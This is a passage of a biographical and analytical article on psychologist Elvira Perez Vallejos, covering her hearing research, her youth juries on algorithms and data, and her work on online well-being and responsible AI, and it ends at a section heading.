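# Elvira Perez Vallejos: career and research in digital mental health and responsible AI

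## Training, university posts and present roles

Elvira Perez Vallejos is Professor of Digital Technology for Mental Health at the University of Nottingham, in England. She trained as a psychologist and works in digital mental health, the use of software, online media and data analysis to prevent, assess or treat mental health problems. Her work is mainly on ethics. She studies how technology affects the well-being and privacy of children, young people and older adults, and she runs sessions in which they debate digital life and recommend changes.

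She has also held senior posts in two national research programmes: the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) Hub, which coordinated British research in that field, and Responsible AI UK (RAi UK), which covers research, skills and partnerships. Women in AI Ethics included her in its 2025 list of one hundred "brilliant women" in the field, according to the University of Nottingham's *Prof Elvira Perez Vallejos named 2025's One of One Hundred Brilliant Women* (2025).

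### Training

According to an aggregator site's copy of her researcher profile, Perez Vallejos earned her psychology degrees at the University of Granada in Spain. Her profiles at MindTech, a Nottingham centre for mental health technology, and in RAi UK's *Professor Elvira Perez Vallejos* list no degrees, and the university and year of her doctorate remain unconfirmed. The most likely source for both is her interview with SPRITE+, a British research network on security, privacy, identity and trust. Horizon Digital Economy Research's *SPRITE + Member Spotlight* describes the interview as covering her training, her route into her current job and a typical working day, but gives no specifics.

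One known paper predates Perez Vallejos's time at Nottingham. *Neural correlates of attending speech and non-speech* (Perez, Meyer and Harrison, 2008) reports the brain's electrical responses while people listened to the same sound either as speech or as noise. Its first author, Elvira Perez, is very probably the same person, because the team page of UnBias, a later project on algorithms, begins its account of Perez Vallejos's background with speech perception and language production.

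*Neural correlates of attending speech and non-speech* also acknowledges a European Union grant, which paid for a training network of seven partners working across phonetics, signal processing, brain imaging and computer modelling. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, lists a plan for 36 person-months of young researchers' time for each partner. Three years is about the length of a doctorate, so the network may have paid for her missing doctorate, but the acknowledgement shows only that the grant supported the study. If she did train there, she was working beside engineers well before she joined a computing institute.

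### From research fellow to professor

Her first Nottingham post, according to the aggregator's copy, was a research fellowship in psychiatry and applied psychology from 2012 to 2014. An old author profile at The Conversation, a news site written by academics, lists a fellowship at the Institute of Mental Health, where she studied "creative practices for mutual recovery" among children and young people. The phrase roughly means shared artistic activity that may benefit everyone taking part, not only the patient. This could be the same fellowship or a later one held alongside her main job.

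In 2014 she became a senior research fellow at Horizon Digital Economy Research, an interdisciplinary institute at the university that studies uses of personal data. She worked there on two projects, CaSMa, which concerned research with social media data, and UnBias, where she was a co-investigator, one of the researchers who share responsibility for a grant. The Economic and Social Research Council funded CaSMa, and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council funded UnBias, according to Horizon's *A new role for Elvira Perez Vallejos*. Computer scientists have a large part in Horizon. Its director during the UnBias years, Derek McAuley, was a professor in the School of Computer Science.

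Her work at Horizon included responsible research and innovation (RRI), a term that appears in almost every later description of her. RRI means anticipating the effects of research, and involving the people it affects, while researchers can still change the work. EPSRC's version has four steps: anticipate, reflect, engage and act.

Suppose a team wants to build an app that detects low mood in teenagers from the way they type. The team first anticipates what the app could lead to, including false alarms and a school or insurer asking for the data. The researchers then reflect on their own motives and assumptions, such as why they expect typing to reveal mood and who gains if it does. They engage with teenagers, parents and clinicians by discussing the plan with them before settling the design. Finally, they act on what they have heard, perhaps by keeping the data on the phone and letting the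 teenager decide who receives an alert, or by dropping the idea. This fourth step is the most demanding because a team can complete the other three and still build exactly what it first intended.

RRI overlaps with the ethics review that universities already require. Ethics committees mostly protect the people who take part in a study, but RRI also covers people outside the study who will be affected by the product.

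She left her Horizon post for an associate professorship at the NIHR Nottingham Biomedical Research Centre (the Nottingham BRC), based at the Institute of Mental Health. Horizon's announcement is undated, but it describes her as having spent the previous three years on CaSMa and UnBias, which points to 2017, and the aggregator's copy is dated October of that year. According to the announcement, she would continue to work with Horizon colleagues on the risks and opportunities of digital life for mental well-being.

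The bodies around this post are easy to confuse:

- The Nottingham BRC is a partnership of the university and the health service. It runs on public money from the National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), and its job is to turn laboratory and clinical findings into treatments and tests. Mental health and technology is one of its themes.
- The Institute of Mental Health brings together the university and the local mental health trust, the part of the National Health Service (NHS) that treats patients. It shares an address with the university's Division of Psychiatry and Applied Psychology.
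- MindTech is an NIHR centre that helps to develop and test technology for mental health care. One of her colleagues there, Charlotte Hall, leads clinical trials of digital treatments for children and young people and studies how such tools enter routine practice.

The move took her from an institute that studies data to a setting where researchers test products on patients. Her profiles from the BRC years still list data ethics, privacy and participatory research, and add machine learning in mental health treatment.

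The date of her professorship is harder to establish. MindTech congratulated her on the promotion, along with Hall and another colleague, Blandine French, in an undated notice. The best clue is a profile at the Digital Futures Group, where she is already listed as a professor and described as "lately" working as guest editor on a special issue of the *Journal of Responsible Technology*. The journal accepted the editors' own contribution to that issue, *Reflections on Responsible Research and Innovation (RRI) for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS)* (Perez Vallejos, Dowthwaite and colleagues, 2023), on 19 January 2023. According to the same profile, she had worked with groups of young people for six years, and one of her papers on youth juries, the discussion sessions she runs with them, dates from 2015. These details suggest that the profile was written in about 2021 or 2022 and that she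 was promoted between late 2017 and then. This inference would be wrong if someone later updated her title without changing the rest of the profile.

### One chair between medicine and computer science

Her profiles differ on which faculty she belongs to. MindTech lists her in the Faculty of Medicine. Her University of Nottingham profile places her chair in the Faculty of Science, although it is on the School of Medicine's website and gives that school's address. The Digital Futures Group describes her as working "between the School of Medicine and Computer Science".

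These affiliations can all be correct. Computer science at Nottingham is part of the Faculty of Science, and British universities often employ a professor through one school while the professor's office, grants and many colleagues are in another. Most likely, her chair formally belongs to computer science and much of her work takes place in psychiatry, though no profile explains the arrangement.

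Her funding also spans computing and health. Most of it has come from EPSRC and NIHR. EPSRC funds engineering and computing research and NIHR funds health research, so a project on the ethics of a therapy app, for example, could plausibly be submitted to either. The Digital Futures Group also names the Arts and Humanities Research Council and the Medical Research Council among her funders.

Her current subject shows why she might want a role in both. In *Prof. Elvira Perez Vallejos wins AI Ethics award*, a University of Nottingham interview after the 2025 award, she described her work as the ethics of AI in end-of-life care and bereavement, a field she calls "deathtech". It includes griefbots, which are chatbots that imitate a dead person, and avatars that add a face and a voice. Her clinical question is whether talking to such a system comforts a mourner or gets in the way of grieving. Her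 other questions concern design and law, such as whether the dead person consented, who controls the data, and how open the makers are about how the system works. She also raised the use of AI in assisted dying, which she thinks is at a very early stage and needs firm guidelines.

Over the next five to ten years she wants to write ethical frameworks for these products and work with developers, policymakers and health professionals to turn research findings into practical rules. In the interview, which is partly an advertisement for studying at Nottingham, she sets out research questions but has no results yet. Her interest follows earlier work at Horizon, where she led MeMa 2.0, a project to arrange personal memories into timelines, with uses that included dementia care and digital archives for the end of life.

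### Current titles

Her professorial title varies between websites. The university usually uses "Professor of Digital Technology for Mental Health", RAi UK uses "Professor of Mental Health and Digital Technology", and MindTech uses "Professor of Digital Technology for Mental Health and Digital Technologies". Nothing suggests that these are separate posts.

It is less certain whether she is still the TAS Hub's director for RRI. Durham University's *Meet the Team* describes her in the present tense as holding that role alongside her RAi UK post. But the same list mentions a TAS "Legacy & Impact" project, whose name suggests the programme is at or near its end, and RAi UK's profile of her omits the role.

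She is also an AI Champion for RAi UK, under a scheme to build a network of advocates for responsible AI in the NHS and the wider health sector. She said in Horizon Digital Economy Research's *Elvira Perez Vallejos named as an RAi UK AI Champion* that AI is no replacement for human care but could make support for well-being more integrated and personal. She called this approach "salutogenic", meaning that it starts from health and resilience.

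| Role | Body | Listed by | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor of Digital Technology for Mental Health | University of Nottingham | University of Nottingham | Current in February 2025 |
| Researcher, Mental Health and Technology theme | Nottingham BRC | MindTech, RAi UK | Listed as current |
| Chair, Equities Pillar | RAi UK | RAi UK, Durham University | Listed as current |
| Member, Responsible Digital Futures group | School of Computer Science, Nottingham | RAi UK, Horizon Digital Economy Research | Listed as current |
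| Co-investigator | Horizon | Horizon Digital Economy Research | Undated |
| AI Champion | RAi UK | Horizon Digital Economy Research | Undated |
| Director of RRI | TAS Hub | Durham University, Digital Futures Group | Possibly ended |

Two profiles are out of date. The Conversation still lists her as an associate professor, and a University of Nottingham press-office entry lists her as a senior research fellow at Horizon, a post she left in about 2017.

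## Laboratory experiments and a literature review on speech and hearing

Perez Vallejos studied hearing before she turned to data and mental health. By August 2011 she was working at a publicly funded hearing research unit in Nottingham, where she studied older adults and their hearing aids. The aggregator's copy of her profile lists a later psychiatry fellowship as her first post in Nottingham.

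### How researchers measure hearing-aid use

Perez and Edmonds (2012), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Measuring and Reporting Hearing Aid Usage*, examined how researchers find out whether older adults wear their hearing aids. An unused aid wastes money and clinic time and leaves the hearing loss untreated. The review cites estimates that about six million people in the UK could benefit from an aid, but that only 1.4 million wear one regularly. Her co-author, Barrie Edmonds, worked at the same unit. The university's online repository lists the paper under Professor Elvira Perez Vallejos, confirming that it is hers.

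A systematic review follows a preset search plan, which makes it harder for reviewers to pick only the studies they like. Perez and Edmonds searched PubMed/MEDLINE, Web of Science and their university's catalogue for "hearing aid" together with each of seven other terms, such as "usage", "non-use" and "satisfaction". They accepted studies published between 1999 and 2011 if the participants were fifty or older, had sensorineural hearing loss (caused by damage to the inner ear or the hearing nerve) and had received an ordinary air-conduction aid. Each study also had to record hearing aid usage in some form.

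The databases returned 1,933 items, of which 46 qualified. The reference lists of those 46 led to another 18, for a total of 64 studies from 16 countries. More than a quarter of the studies came from reference lists, which suggests that the search terms missed a fair amount of relevant work.

Both authors scored every study independently, from 0 to 2 on each of six criteria, and then agreed on a final score.

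| Criterion | Studies scoring 2 | Studies scoring 1 | Studies scoring 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study design | 11 | 30 | 24 |
| Choice of outcome measures | 32 | 25 | 7 |
| Reporting of usage | 38 | 16 | 10 |
| Cross-checking of usage | 7 | 13 | 44 |
| Reporting of age | 48 | 14 | 2 |
| Reporting of hearing tests | 26 | 24 | 14 |

Perez and Edmonds rated five studies as high quality, 35 as moderate, 22 as low and two as very low. Half of the score depends on how fully a paper reports its data, so a well-run trial with poor reporting could score only 6 out of 12 and be graded "low". The scores for study design add up to 65, one more than the number of studies, but this error does not affect the main result.

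The review found fifteen ways of measuring hearing aid use. Standard questionnaires were the most common, followed by questionnaires that researchers wrote themselves. Other studies used interviews, diaries or the electronic log inside the aid, and one used battery consumption.

Even the standard questionnaires measure hearing-aid use differently. The International Outcome Inventory for Hearing Aids (IOI-HA) measures how many hours a person wears the aid on an average day. The Glasgow Hearing Aid Benefit Profile (GHABP) measures the proportion of time the person wears it in a particular situation, such as watching television with others. A woman who wore her aid throughout a weekly choir rehearsal and at no other time would get the top usage score on the GHABP for that situation and almost the bottom score on the IOI-HA. The GHABP score shows whether the aid serves the purpose she cares about,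 but hours are much easier to compare between patients and studies.

Terms such as "regular user" were harder to interpret because studies seldom gave a cut-off in hours or days. Even "non-user" could be unclear. In one Dutch study, 241 of 367 people with severe hearing loss "did not make use of a hearing aid", but Perez and Edmonds could not tell whether they owned an aid and did not wear it or had never had one.

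As a result, the review could not estimate what share of patients use their hearing aids, or for how long. In addition, 44 of the 64 studies did not cross-check their figures on use. Patients may overstate their use to please a clinician, and an electronic log keeps counting if the owner forgets to switch the aid off, so self-reports and logs are best used together.

The evidence on who wears their hearing aids was also mixed. Thirteen studies tested whether people with worse hearing used their aids more, and only three found a significant link. Of eight studies that looked at age, five found no association, two found less use after about 75, and one found the most use among people over 80. Inconsistent measures may explain some of this disagreement.

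Perez and Edmonds wanted researchers to define labels such as "regular" in hours or days and to check self-reports against another measure, preferably an objective one, but they did not ask every clinic to adopt the same questionnaire. They also suggested asking how much more time people could spend doing things they enjoy because of their hearing aid. None of the questionnaires in the review could measure this, because none recorded how people had spent their time before they got a hearing aid.

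The finding of inconsistency is convincing, though the inconsistency arose partly because the studies had different aims. Usage was the main outcome in only ten of them, and researchers mainly interested in satisfaction or speech understanding had less reason to report hours of wear carefully.

### Hearing aids and the timing of sound

Perez Vallejos also tested patients herself. In *Sensitivity to temporal fine structure and hearing-aid outcomes in older adults*, Perez, McCormack and Edmonds (2014) followed 75 people in Nottingham who were getting their first hearing aid. This paper can also be firmly attributed to her, because it lists her address at the Institute of Mental Health and the same e-mail address as the repository.

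The study examined temporal fine structure, the rapid vibrations within a sound wave. The brain compares their timing at the two ears to work out whether a sound comes from the left or the right. Two people with the same result on a standard hearing test can differ in how well they do this, so the team thought it might explain why some patients benefit more from their hearing aids than others.

In the test, each person listened through headphones to two sets of four tones. In one set, every tone was identical in both ears. In the other, the second and fourth tones were out of step between the ears, which makes a tone seem to move inside the head. The listener had to choose the set that seemed to move. The mismatch started at half a cycle, or one thousandth of a second at this pitch, and the program reduced it as the listener succeeded. The 49 people who could follow this procedure formed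 the "good sensitivity" group. The other 26 had trouble even with the largest mismatch, and the program gave them forty more trials at that setting.

Before the fitting, the good-sensitivity group was more confident about locating sounds and about sound quality. Perez, McCormack and Edmonds had already reported this in *The relationship between temporal and spectral processing of sound*, a 2011 symposium paper on 80 people from the same project. They also measured how well people detected short gaps in a noise and picked out a tone from noise. Neither skill was related to the difficulties people reported in daily life.

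People with poor sensitivity reported more improvement with their aids than people with good sensitivity, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The difference was statistically significant for sound quality after three months, and for both speech and sound quality after six. On average, people with good sensitivity reported that their spatial hearing had got worse.

Perez and colleagues suggested that people who started with worse hearing in daily life had more room to improve, and perhaps lower expectations. They proposed that clinics could use the test to prepare patients for what a hearing aid will do. The evidence is weak, because the study did not measure expectations and the improvement scores relied on people remembering how well they had heard months earlier. Only 54 of the 75 participants came to the six-month appointment, and sensitivity was related to the results on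 just one of the three questionnaires.

The other two questionnaires, the IOI-HA and the GHABP, gave different results, as expected from the review. Between three and six months, reported use rose on the IOI-HA but not on the GHABP. A clear strength of the GHABP was that patients could add their own listening situations. The 26 people who did so rated these situations as harder and more worrying than the four standard ones.

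### One sound heard as a syllable and as a chirp

The evidence that Perez Vallejos did the earlier speech research is less direct. Its author was a doctoral student at the University of Liverpool under Georg Meyer, according to a 2004 software manual, and Meyer also co-authored the 2008 brain-response study. MindTech lists experimental psychology among Perez Vallejos's areas of experience, which fits with her UnBias biography. They are very likely the same person, in which case she studied for her doctorate at Liverpool and had not finished it by January 2004.

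The 2008 study was part of a long dispute over whether the brain has a separate system for speech. Supporters argue that listeners recognise speech by working out the mouth movements that produced it, and that no general hearing system could do this. One of their main pieces of evidence is duplex perception. Experimenters take an artificial syllable, cut out a short glide in pitch, and play the glide to one ear and the rest of the syllable to the other. Listeners hear a chirp and a complete syllable at the same time, as though two systems were processing the glide.

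In the usual version, each ear gets a different sound, so a difference between the two sides of the brain might come from the ears and have nothing to do with speech. Perez and colleagues avoided this problem by playing the same sound to both ears. People listened for the syllable "em" in one condition and for the chirp in the other. The sound was the same in both conditions, so any change in the brain's response should come from the way people were listening.

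The researchers recorded the brain's electrical activity with electrodes on the scalp and compared the sequence of peaks that follows a sound. Twelve unpaid volunteers aged 18 to 42 took part. The researchers excluded two because interference had spoiled more than 45% of their recordings, which apparently left ten. Participants identified their target correctly in 87.82% of trials.

Perez and colleagues reported that the earliest peak did not differ significantly between the tasks. The next peak, N1, was stronger on the left when people listened for speech, and the two later peaks differed between the tasks in size, timing and left-right balance. The team then modelled where in the brain the signals could have come from. One source in the left auditory cortex and one in the right could account for the signals during roughly the first quarter of a second in both tasks. After that, the model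 required a third source for the chirp task, in the left anterior cingulate cortex, further forward in the brain. The researchers concluded that listening for speech changes the activity of ordinary hearing areas and does not involve a separate speech centre.

A study of ten people can detect a large, consistent effect, especially when each person does both tasks and can be compared with themselves. The N1 difference is therefore worth taking seriously, though it needs repeating in a bigger group. The evidence against a separate speech centre is much weaker. Scalp recordings locate activity only roughly, and different arrangements of sources can produce the same pattern, so the study could easily have missed a small speech area inside or beside the auditory cortex.

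The speech task may also have been harder than the chirp task, in which case some of the difference in brain activity may reflect extra effort. When the team played a control syllable, "en", people wrongly reported hearing their target 12.54% of the time in the speech task and 3.02% of the time in the chirp task. This difference in error rates was not statistically significant, but with so few people a real one could have gone undetected.

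### Oreja and the HOARSE network

During her doctorate she spent time in New York at LabROSA, a laboratory in Columbia University's Department of Electrical Engineering. There she and Raul Rodriguez-Esteban, an engineer and fellow doctoral student, made a program called Oreja, Spanish for "ear". In *Oreja… for the design of psychoacoustic experiments*, Perez and Rodriguez-Esteban (2004) thank Dan Ellis for supervising the project and the Fulbright programme for a scholarship. The manual's biographical note identifies Perez as the Fulbright scholar.

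The idea for Oreja came from an experiment in which other researchers removed bands of frequencies from speech to see how well people could still understand it. Perez wanted to cover the bands with noise instead, but found no simple program for doing so. The manual explains that "psychologists know little about signal processing". Oreja was meant to let them, and researchers in fields such as linguistics, alter speech without engineering skills.

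The user loads a recording, which Oreja splits into ten frequency bands with filters that imitate the inner ear. The user selects some of the bands and a stretch of time. In a second window, the user can make changes such as adding noise or another voice, altering the volume, playing a band backwards, or replacing speech with a few pure tones that sound like "a talking robot". The user can listen to the result, undo it or save it for an experiment.

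The first version of Oreja only partly met its aim. It ran inside MATLAB, a technical programming environment, and users who wanted a different chirp had to close Oreja and edit the code. They also had to add randomly timed noises by hand, one at a time.

The manual also lists her as a member of HOARSE (Hearing, Organisation And Recognition of Speech in Europe), the European training network whose grant supported the 2008 study. It began in September 2002 with four years of funding and employed doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. Phil Green, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, coordinated it. The network aimed to understand how people produce and hear speech and to use that knowledge in speech technology, for instance to help computers recognise speech in noisy or echoing rooms. One of its five themes linked speech perception to processing in the brain, which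 was the subject of the 2008 experiment.

It is unclear how she joined the network. Its 2002 announcement lists Keele University as a partner but not Liverpool. The network allowed students who had already started a doctorate to spend part of their time on placements with the partners, so she may have joined that way.

### What she carried into later work

Perez Vallejos still uses questionnaires and still includes older adults in her studies. She also continued to work with engineers and computer scientists, but brain recordings and listening tests do not appear in her later profiles. The Digital Futures Group lists co-design and youth juries as her methods.

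Participants in the hearing studies picked out sounds and answered questions that researchers had written. The blank spaces on the Glasgow questionnaire were their main chance to raise something of their own. In the later youth juries, participants mainly give their own views.

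## Youth juries and surveys on algorithms, data and trust

Perez Vallejos began working on digital ethics in 2014, when she joined the Citizen-centric Approaches to Social Media Analysis (CaSMa) project at Horizon. Social media gave researchers a vast record of human behaviour, but the people who wrote it had never agreed to take part in a study. The CaSMa team wanted to give those people more control over their data, including a practical way to withdraw consent, according to Horizon Digital Economy Research's *CaSMa*. The ESRC gave the project more than £400,000, according to the University of Nottingham's *Protecting our rights to privacy and digital dignity* (2015).

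The EPSRC then funded UnBias, a project on the algorithms that decide which search results, news and adverts people see, and whether those decisions are fair. Horizon worked on it with the University of Oxford, where Marina Jirotka specialised in responsible innovation.

Horizon led CaSMa, but the principal investigators of both grants are unconfirmed. *A call to action* (2024), by Virginia Portillo, Liz Dowthwaite and colleagues, credits Perez Vallejos with supervising the UnBias jury study and helping to design it. It also credits her, Jirotka and Ansgar Koene, a Horizon researcher who had also worked on CaSMa, with raising funds. Portillo, Dowthwaite and Helen Creswick, also at Horizon, did much of the fieldwork and analysis.

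### Using young people's posts for research

The problem of consent is most serious when the posts concern mental health. In *Accessing Online Data for Youth Mental Health Research*, Perez Vallejos, Koene and colleagues (2017) discussed a study they hoped to run with Kooth, a free online counselling service for young people in the UK. Kooth has a forum where users support one another, and its software and moderators remove unsuitable posts. Nobody had analysed the removed posts systematically. A filter that deletes a message for swearing may also delete a sign that the writer is in danger, so studying the removed posts could make the forum safer.

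Any researcher could register on such a forum and copy what people write. Perez Vallejos and her colleagues rejected the argument that this is acceptable because the researcher only reads and the findings may help many people. Users post for comfort, perhaps while too distressed to think about who is watching, and secret copying could destroy their trust in the service. Data protection law also applies to researchers, even when their cause is good.

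The team distinguished between public, private and open data, since a publicly readable post is not necessarily free to reuse. They recommended working with the service provider and giving users a clear choice on the site itself to opt in or out. The scientific drawback is that the most distressed users may be the least likely to opt in, but this seems acceptable when the users are children in counselling.

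*Advancing youth co-design of ethical guidelines for AI-powered digital mental health tools* (Figueroa, Ramos and colleagues, 2025) found that existing guidelines did not meet young people's particular needs. *Governing Ethical Tensions in Youth Digital Mental Health Research* (Ørjasæter, Rennick-Egglestone and colleagues, 2026) describes four unresolved tensions from a Norwegian project that young people helped develop.

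### A youth jury from start to finish

A youth jury is a discussion group that ends in recommendations. The CaSMa team helped run an early series for 5Rights, a campaign for five digital rights for children: to remove content, to know who holds their data, to have safety and support, to make informed choices and to learn digital skills. *A comparison of presentation methods for conducting youth juries* (Dowthwaite, Perez Vallejos and colleagues, 2019) describes 16 sessions in Nottingham, Leeds and London, with 216 people aged 11 to 20.

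The organisers recruited mainly through youth clubs and community groups, and later also through schools. Anyone under 16 needed a signature from a parent, teacher or other responsible adult. Each session lasted about two hours, and participants received a £10 shopping voucher.

The jurors first answered ten multiple-choice questions, such as whether they knew how to delete something they had posted and how much say they had in the digital world. They then watched five scenes of two or three minutes each. In one, an actor playing the Internet takes a girl shopping. One shop has her shoe size and another has stored her credit card number. She asks how many people have this information, and the actor says around 56.

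After each scene the jurors split into groups of six to eight and talked for 15 to 20 minutes. A facilitator made sure everyone had a chance to speak, told them there were no right answers and asked what should change. At the end the jurors filled in a second questionnaire, with three questions about what they had learned and eleven statements to score from 1 to 10.

Nine of the juries watched live actors and seven watched a video of the same scenes. Dowthwaite and her colleagues wanted to know whether video, which is much cheaper, would work as well.

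| Response after the session | Live actors | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Learned something new about how the internet works | 92% | 94% |
| Changed their mind about how digital technology should work | 50% | 41% |
| Want it to be easier to remove embarrassing content | 84% | 83% |
| Disagree that websites may pass on visitors' details | 79% | 76% |
| Feel confident they can influence digital technology for young people | 53% | 33% |
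| Feel in charge of what happens to them online | 53% | 36% |

The researchers concluded that video works just as well, and put the films online for teachers. Their conclusion is reasonable for starting a discussion, but the last two differences are large and statistically significant. The actors may not have caused them, because the live juries also had a more experienced facilitator and always met outside school, while at least a third of the video juries met in school. Jurors' answers can evidently depend on how and where a session takes place.

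Dowthwaite and her colleagues also concluded that most jurors left feeling they had more say than before, but the figures do not establish this. Before the session, 64% of the live group and 59% of the video group thought they had some say in how the digital world works. The later question was about confidence in their own influence, and its wording and scale were different, so the answers cannot show a rise. The study also had no comparison group that skipped the session, and no survey weeks later to check whether any change of mind lasted.

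### Algorithms and well-being

The UnBias team adapted the youth jury method for algorithms and recruited jurors by writing to schools in the Midlands. The first 14 juries, in February and March 2017, were mostly discussions based on slides. In the second series, from November 2017 to April 2018, jurors handled objects that a group of young advisers had helped to design. One was a covered box with a slot, which stood for an algorithm because data went in but nobody could see what happened inside. Jurors also sorted cards showing types of data. Many jurors would give a company their shoe size or taste in music but not their home address, phone number or school.

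Portillo and her colleagues count 25 juries and 260 participants, nearly all of them under 18. UnBias' *Youth Juries* (2018), a report for the participants, gives a total of 27 juries. The extra two are probably the pilot sessions from which UnBias recruited its advisers.

*The impact of algorithmic decision-making processes on young people's well-being* (Perez Vallejos, Dowthwaite and colleagues, 2021) is the main paper on well-being from this work. Creswick, Portillo, Koene, Jirotka and Derek McAuley were among its co-authors. The paper draws on discussions and surveys with 260 young people, who valued the convenience, entertainment and personalised search results that algorithms gave them. They also worried about privacy, safety and whom to trust, and the authors concluded that these worries can have a significant effect on well-being.

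The 260 are almost certainly the participants in Portillo's 2024 paper, since the total, the method and most of the team match. The two papers therefore do not confirm each other independently, but the later one gives detailed survey figures:

- 80.4% used search engines several times a day, yet 45.4% knew only a little about how these services rank information, and another 24.2% knew not much or nothing.
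- 49.2% wanted their online experience to be more personalised, while 45.0% thought websites should not influence which information people see.
- In the second series, 45.7% thought big technology companies had a lot of power over their lives. About two thirds of this group, or 31.0% of all participants in the series, thought it was too much.

Young people were not hostile to personalisation itself, but several complained that it worked badly. One juror's feed was full of adverts for pregnancy tests and make-up, and others were annoyed when a site kept recommending things they did not like. A more serious worry was that a site might hide something important, or opinions they disagreed with, without their knowing.

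These results are good evidence of what bothers young people, but weak evidence that algorithms harm their mental health. To show harm, researchers would need to measure well-being over time, or compare young people with different kinds of feed. The findings are also from 2017 and 2018, before the rise of AI chatbots.

*Algorithmic recommendation and adolescent mental health* (2026), a more recent study by another team, suggests how harm might happen. Its young participants thought single posts mattered less than repeated exposure to similar material, which interacted with their mood and with life at home and school. On this account, one sad video may do little, but a feed that keeps showing them to someone who is already low could matter a lot. This evidence too comes from what young people told researchers, so it suggests what to measure but does not establish that harm happens this way.

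### What the jurors asked for

Terms and conditions particularly frustrated jurors. In *They don't really listen to people* (2019), Creswick, Dowthwaite and colleagues analysed the first 14 UnBias juries and found that many jurors accepted terms they could not understand ("I just tick it anyway," one said) because they could not access the site otherwise.

Most jurors wanted companies to write short, simple terms, though one would accept ten bullet points and another would read only three. Some wanted tick boxes that would let them use a site while refusing the sale of their data. One proposed that companies e-mail users after selling their data, tell them who had bought it and let them object. Others wanted to switch algorithms off or adjust them.

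Jurors also considered how a company should explain an algorithm. The facilitators showed them a flowchart, some computer code and an equation that Facebook had used to describe its news feed. Few jurors thought code would help. "Don't release the code, release what the code does," one said. The jurors wanted to know why a site had recommended something and which of their data it had used.

Many jurors wanted the government to introduce stricter rules on advertising, algorithms and fake news, and lessons about algorithms in school. In the second series, 72.4% agreed that government should do more to keep the internet safe and neutral. But one juror pointed out that people disagree about what is ethical, and another asked how regulators could keep up with the technology. Portillo and her colleagues go further than the jurors and call for a dedicated regulatory body to oversee transparency.

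The sessions probably strengthened some of these demands. *Theme 1*, UnBias' guide for people running their own juries, recommends describing two or three real cases of algorithmic discrimination before discussing regulation. Jurors need some information to have a useful discussion, but they are more likely to ask for rules if they have just heard about discrimination. A fairer test would add cases where an algorithm treated people better than a human had, or where regulation had failed.

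Dowthwaite and her colleagues accept that people who sign up for a jury may already be interested in the subject. This matters little for comparing actors with video, but 72.4% is therefore not an estimate for British teenagers in general.

Creswick and her co-authors, who included the philosopher Christopher Woodard, give two reasons for consulting young people directly. Adults often misjudge what teenagers will understand, so asking them is the best way to write terms they can follow. Ignoring young people on the assumption that they have nothing useful to say may also be unjust in itself. Creswick and her colleagues acknowledge the objection that adults can use such exercises to disguise their own agenda.

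The jurors produced specific ideas, such as sending an e-mail after a data sale, that a multiple-choice survey would have missed. Juries are good for finding out what problems exist and how young people would solve them, but they are a poor measure of how many young people agree.

### Influence on policy

Perez Vallejos and her colleagues presented the jurors' views to policymakers. In a post for the UnBias team, Perez Vallejos announced the launch of the 5Rights jury report at Parliament (Perez Vallejos, 2017, *Announcement*). In 2018 the team sent evidence to a parliamentary inquiry into the effects of social media and screen use on young people's health. It also gave evidence to the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, which was drafting its Age Appropriate Design Code. The code requires online services that children are likely to use to give clear information,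 collect little data and set strong privacy defaults.

It is much less certain whether this evidence changed anything. Portillo and her colleagues write only that the jurors' demands are "in line with" the code, not that they shaped it. Children's charities and campaigners were pressing for similar protections, and European data protection law already required plain language for children. Showing influence would require a passage in the code, or in the regulator's account of its reasoning, that relies on the juries.

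According to her Digital Futures Group profile, she has brought young people's concerns to the forefront of policy. In Futurum Careers' *Can we trust what we see online?*, she promised a "direct channel" between 16-to-25-year-olds and central government, but the project was only starting.

The evidence of use outside government is firmer. The accountancy firm Ernst & Young commissioned an extension of the UnBias Fairness Toolkit, a set of materials for discussing algorithms. The extension was for people who make decisions about AI. Koene later worked for the firm, so a personal connection may have helped.

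### A measure of online well-being and trust

The juries had shown that young people worried about trust, but not how trust relates to well-being. Ong, Dowthwaite and colleagues, including Perez Vallejos, found 56 scales of subjective well-being, none designed for life online, in their review *Measuring Online Wellbeing* (2021).

Dowthwaite, Perez Vallejos and colleagues had already begun to build such a measure. For *Developing a Measure of Online Wellbeing and User Trust* (2020), they tried out questions on 74 people in nine workshops between April and July 2019. Forty were over 65 and 34 were aged 16 to 25. Two thirds of participants thought the online world affected their well-being, and most of these thought the effect was negative.

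The result was a pair of prototype questionnaires:

| Questionnaire | Part | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Online Wellbeing Scale | Online activities | 6 |
| | Confidence in digital skills | 6 |
| | Autonomy, competence and connection with others | 18 |
| | Positive and negative feelings | 12 |
| Trust Index | Importance of trust | 6 |
| | Belief that websites are trustworthy | 6 |
| | Situations that affect trust | 16 |
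| | Whether online activity affects well-being | 1 |

The team tested the workshop questions with Cronbach's alpha, a score that rises towards 1 when people answer related questions consistently. About 0.7 is usually acceptable. Confidence in digital skills reached 0.83 after the team dropped one question, and the questions about feelings also scored well. Autonomy scored only 0.58 and competence 0.45, and the best score for the original trust statements was 0.25. The team replaced the autonomy, competence and connection questions with a simpler set from another questionnaire and divided trust into separate parts, so much of the prototype was new and still needed testing.

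Dowthwaite, Perez Vallejos and colleagues report the results of that test in *An Exploration of how Trust Online Relates to Psychological and Subjective Wellbeing* (2023). They surveyed a different group of 260 people online, all over 16. The questions about trust in websites now scored 0.87, but those about satisfaction with autonomy scored only 0.50. This weakness is awkward because loss of control was one of the jurors' main complaints.

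People who trusted websites more tended to have more positive feelings online relative to negative ones. The correlation was weak, at 0.32 where 1 is a perfect match, and a single survey cannot show which came first. Trust may make people feel better, or a bad experience such as a scam may damage both trust and mood. About 80% of the respondents had at least an undergraduate qualification, so the results may not hold for less educated users or for younger teenagers. The researchers had planned a principal components analysis to test whether the parts of each questionnaire measure separate things, but they do not list it among the methods in the 2023 paper.

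## Co-design in mental health and work on responsible AI programmes

The youth juries mostly gathered opinions on technology that already existed. In several mental health projects, Perez Vallejos has also used co-design, in which the people who will use a product help to make it.

Little is documented about her early research on creative practice and mutual recovery beyond a mention in her profile at The Conversation. The activities she studied, the number of participants and her findings are unconfirmed.

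### Animated films made with young people

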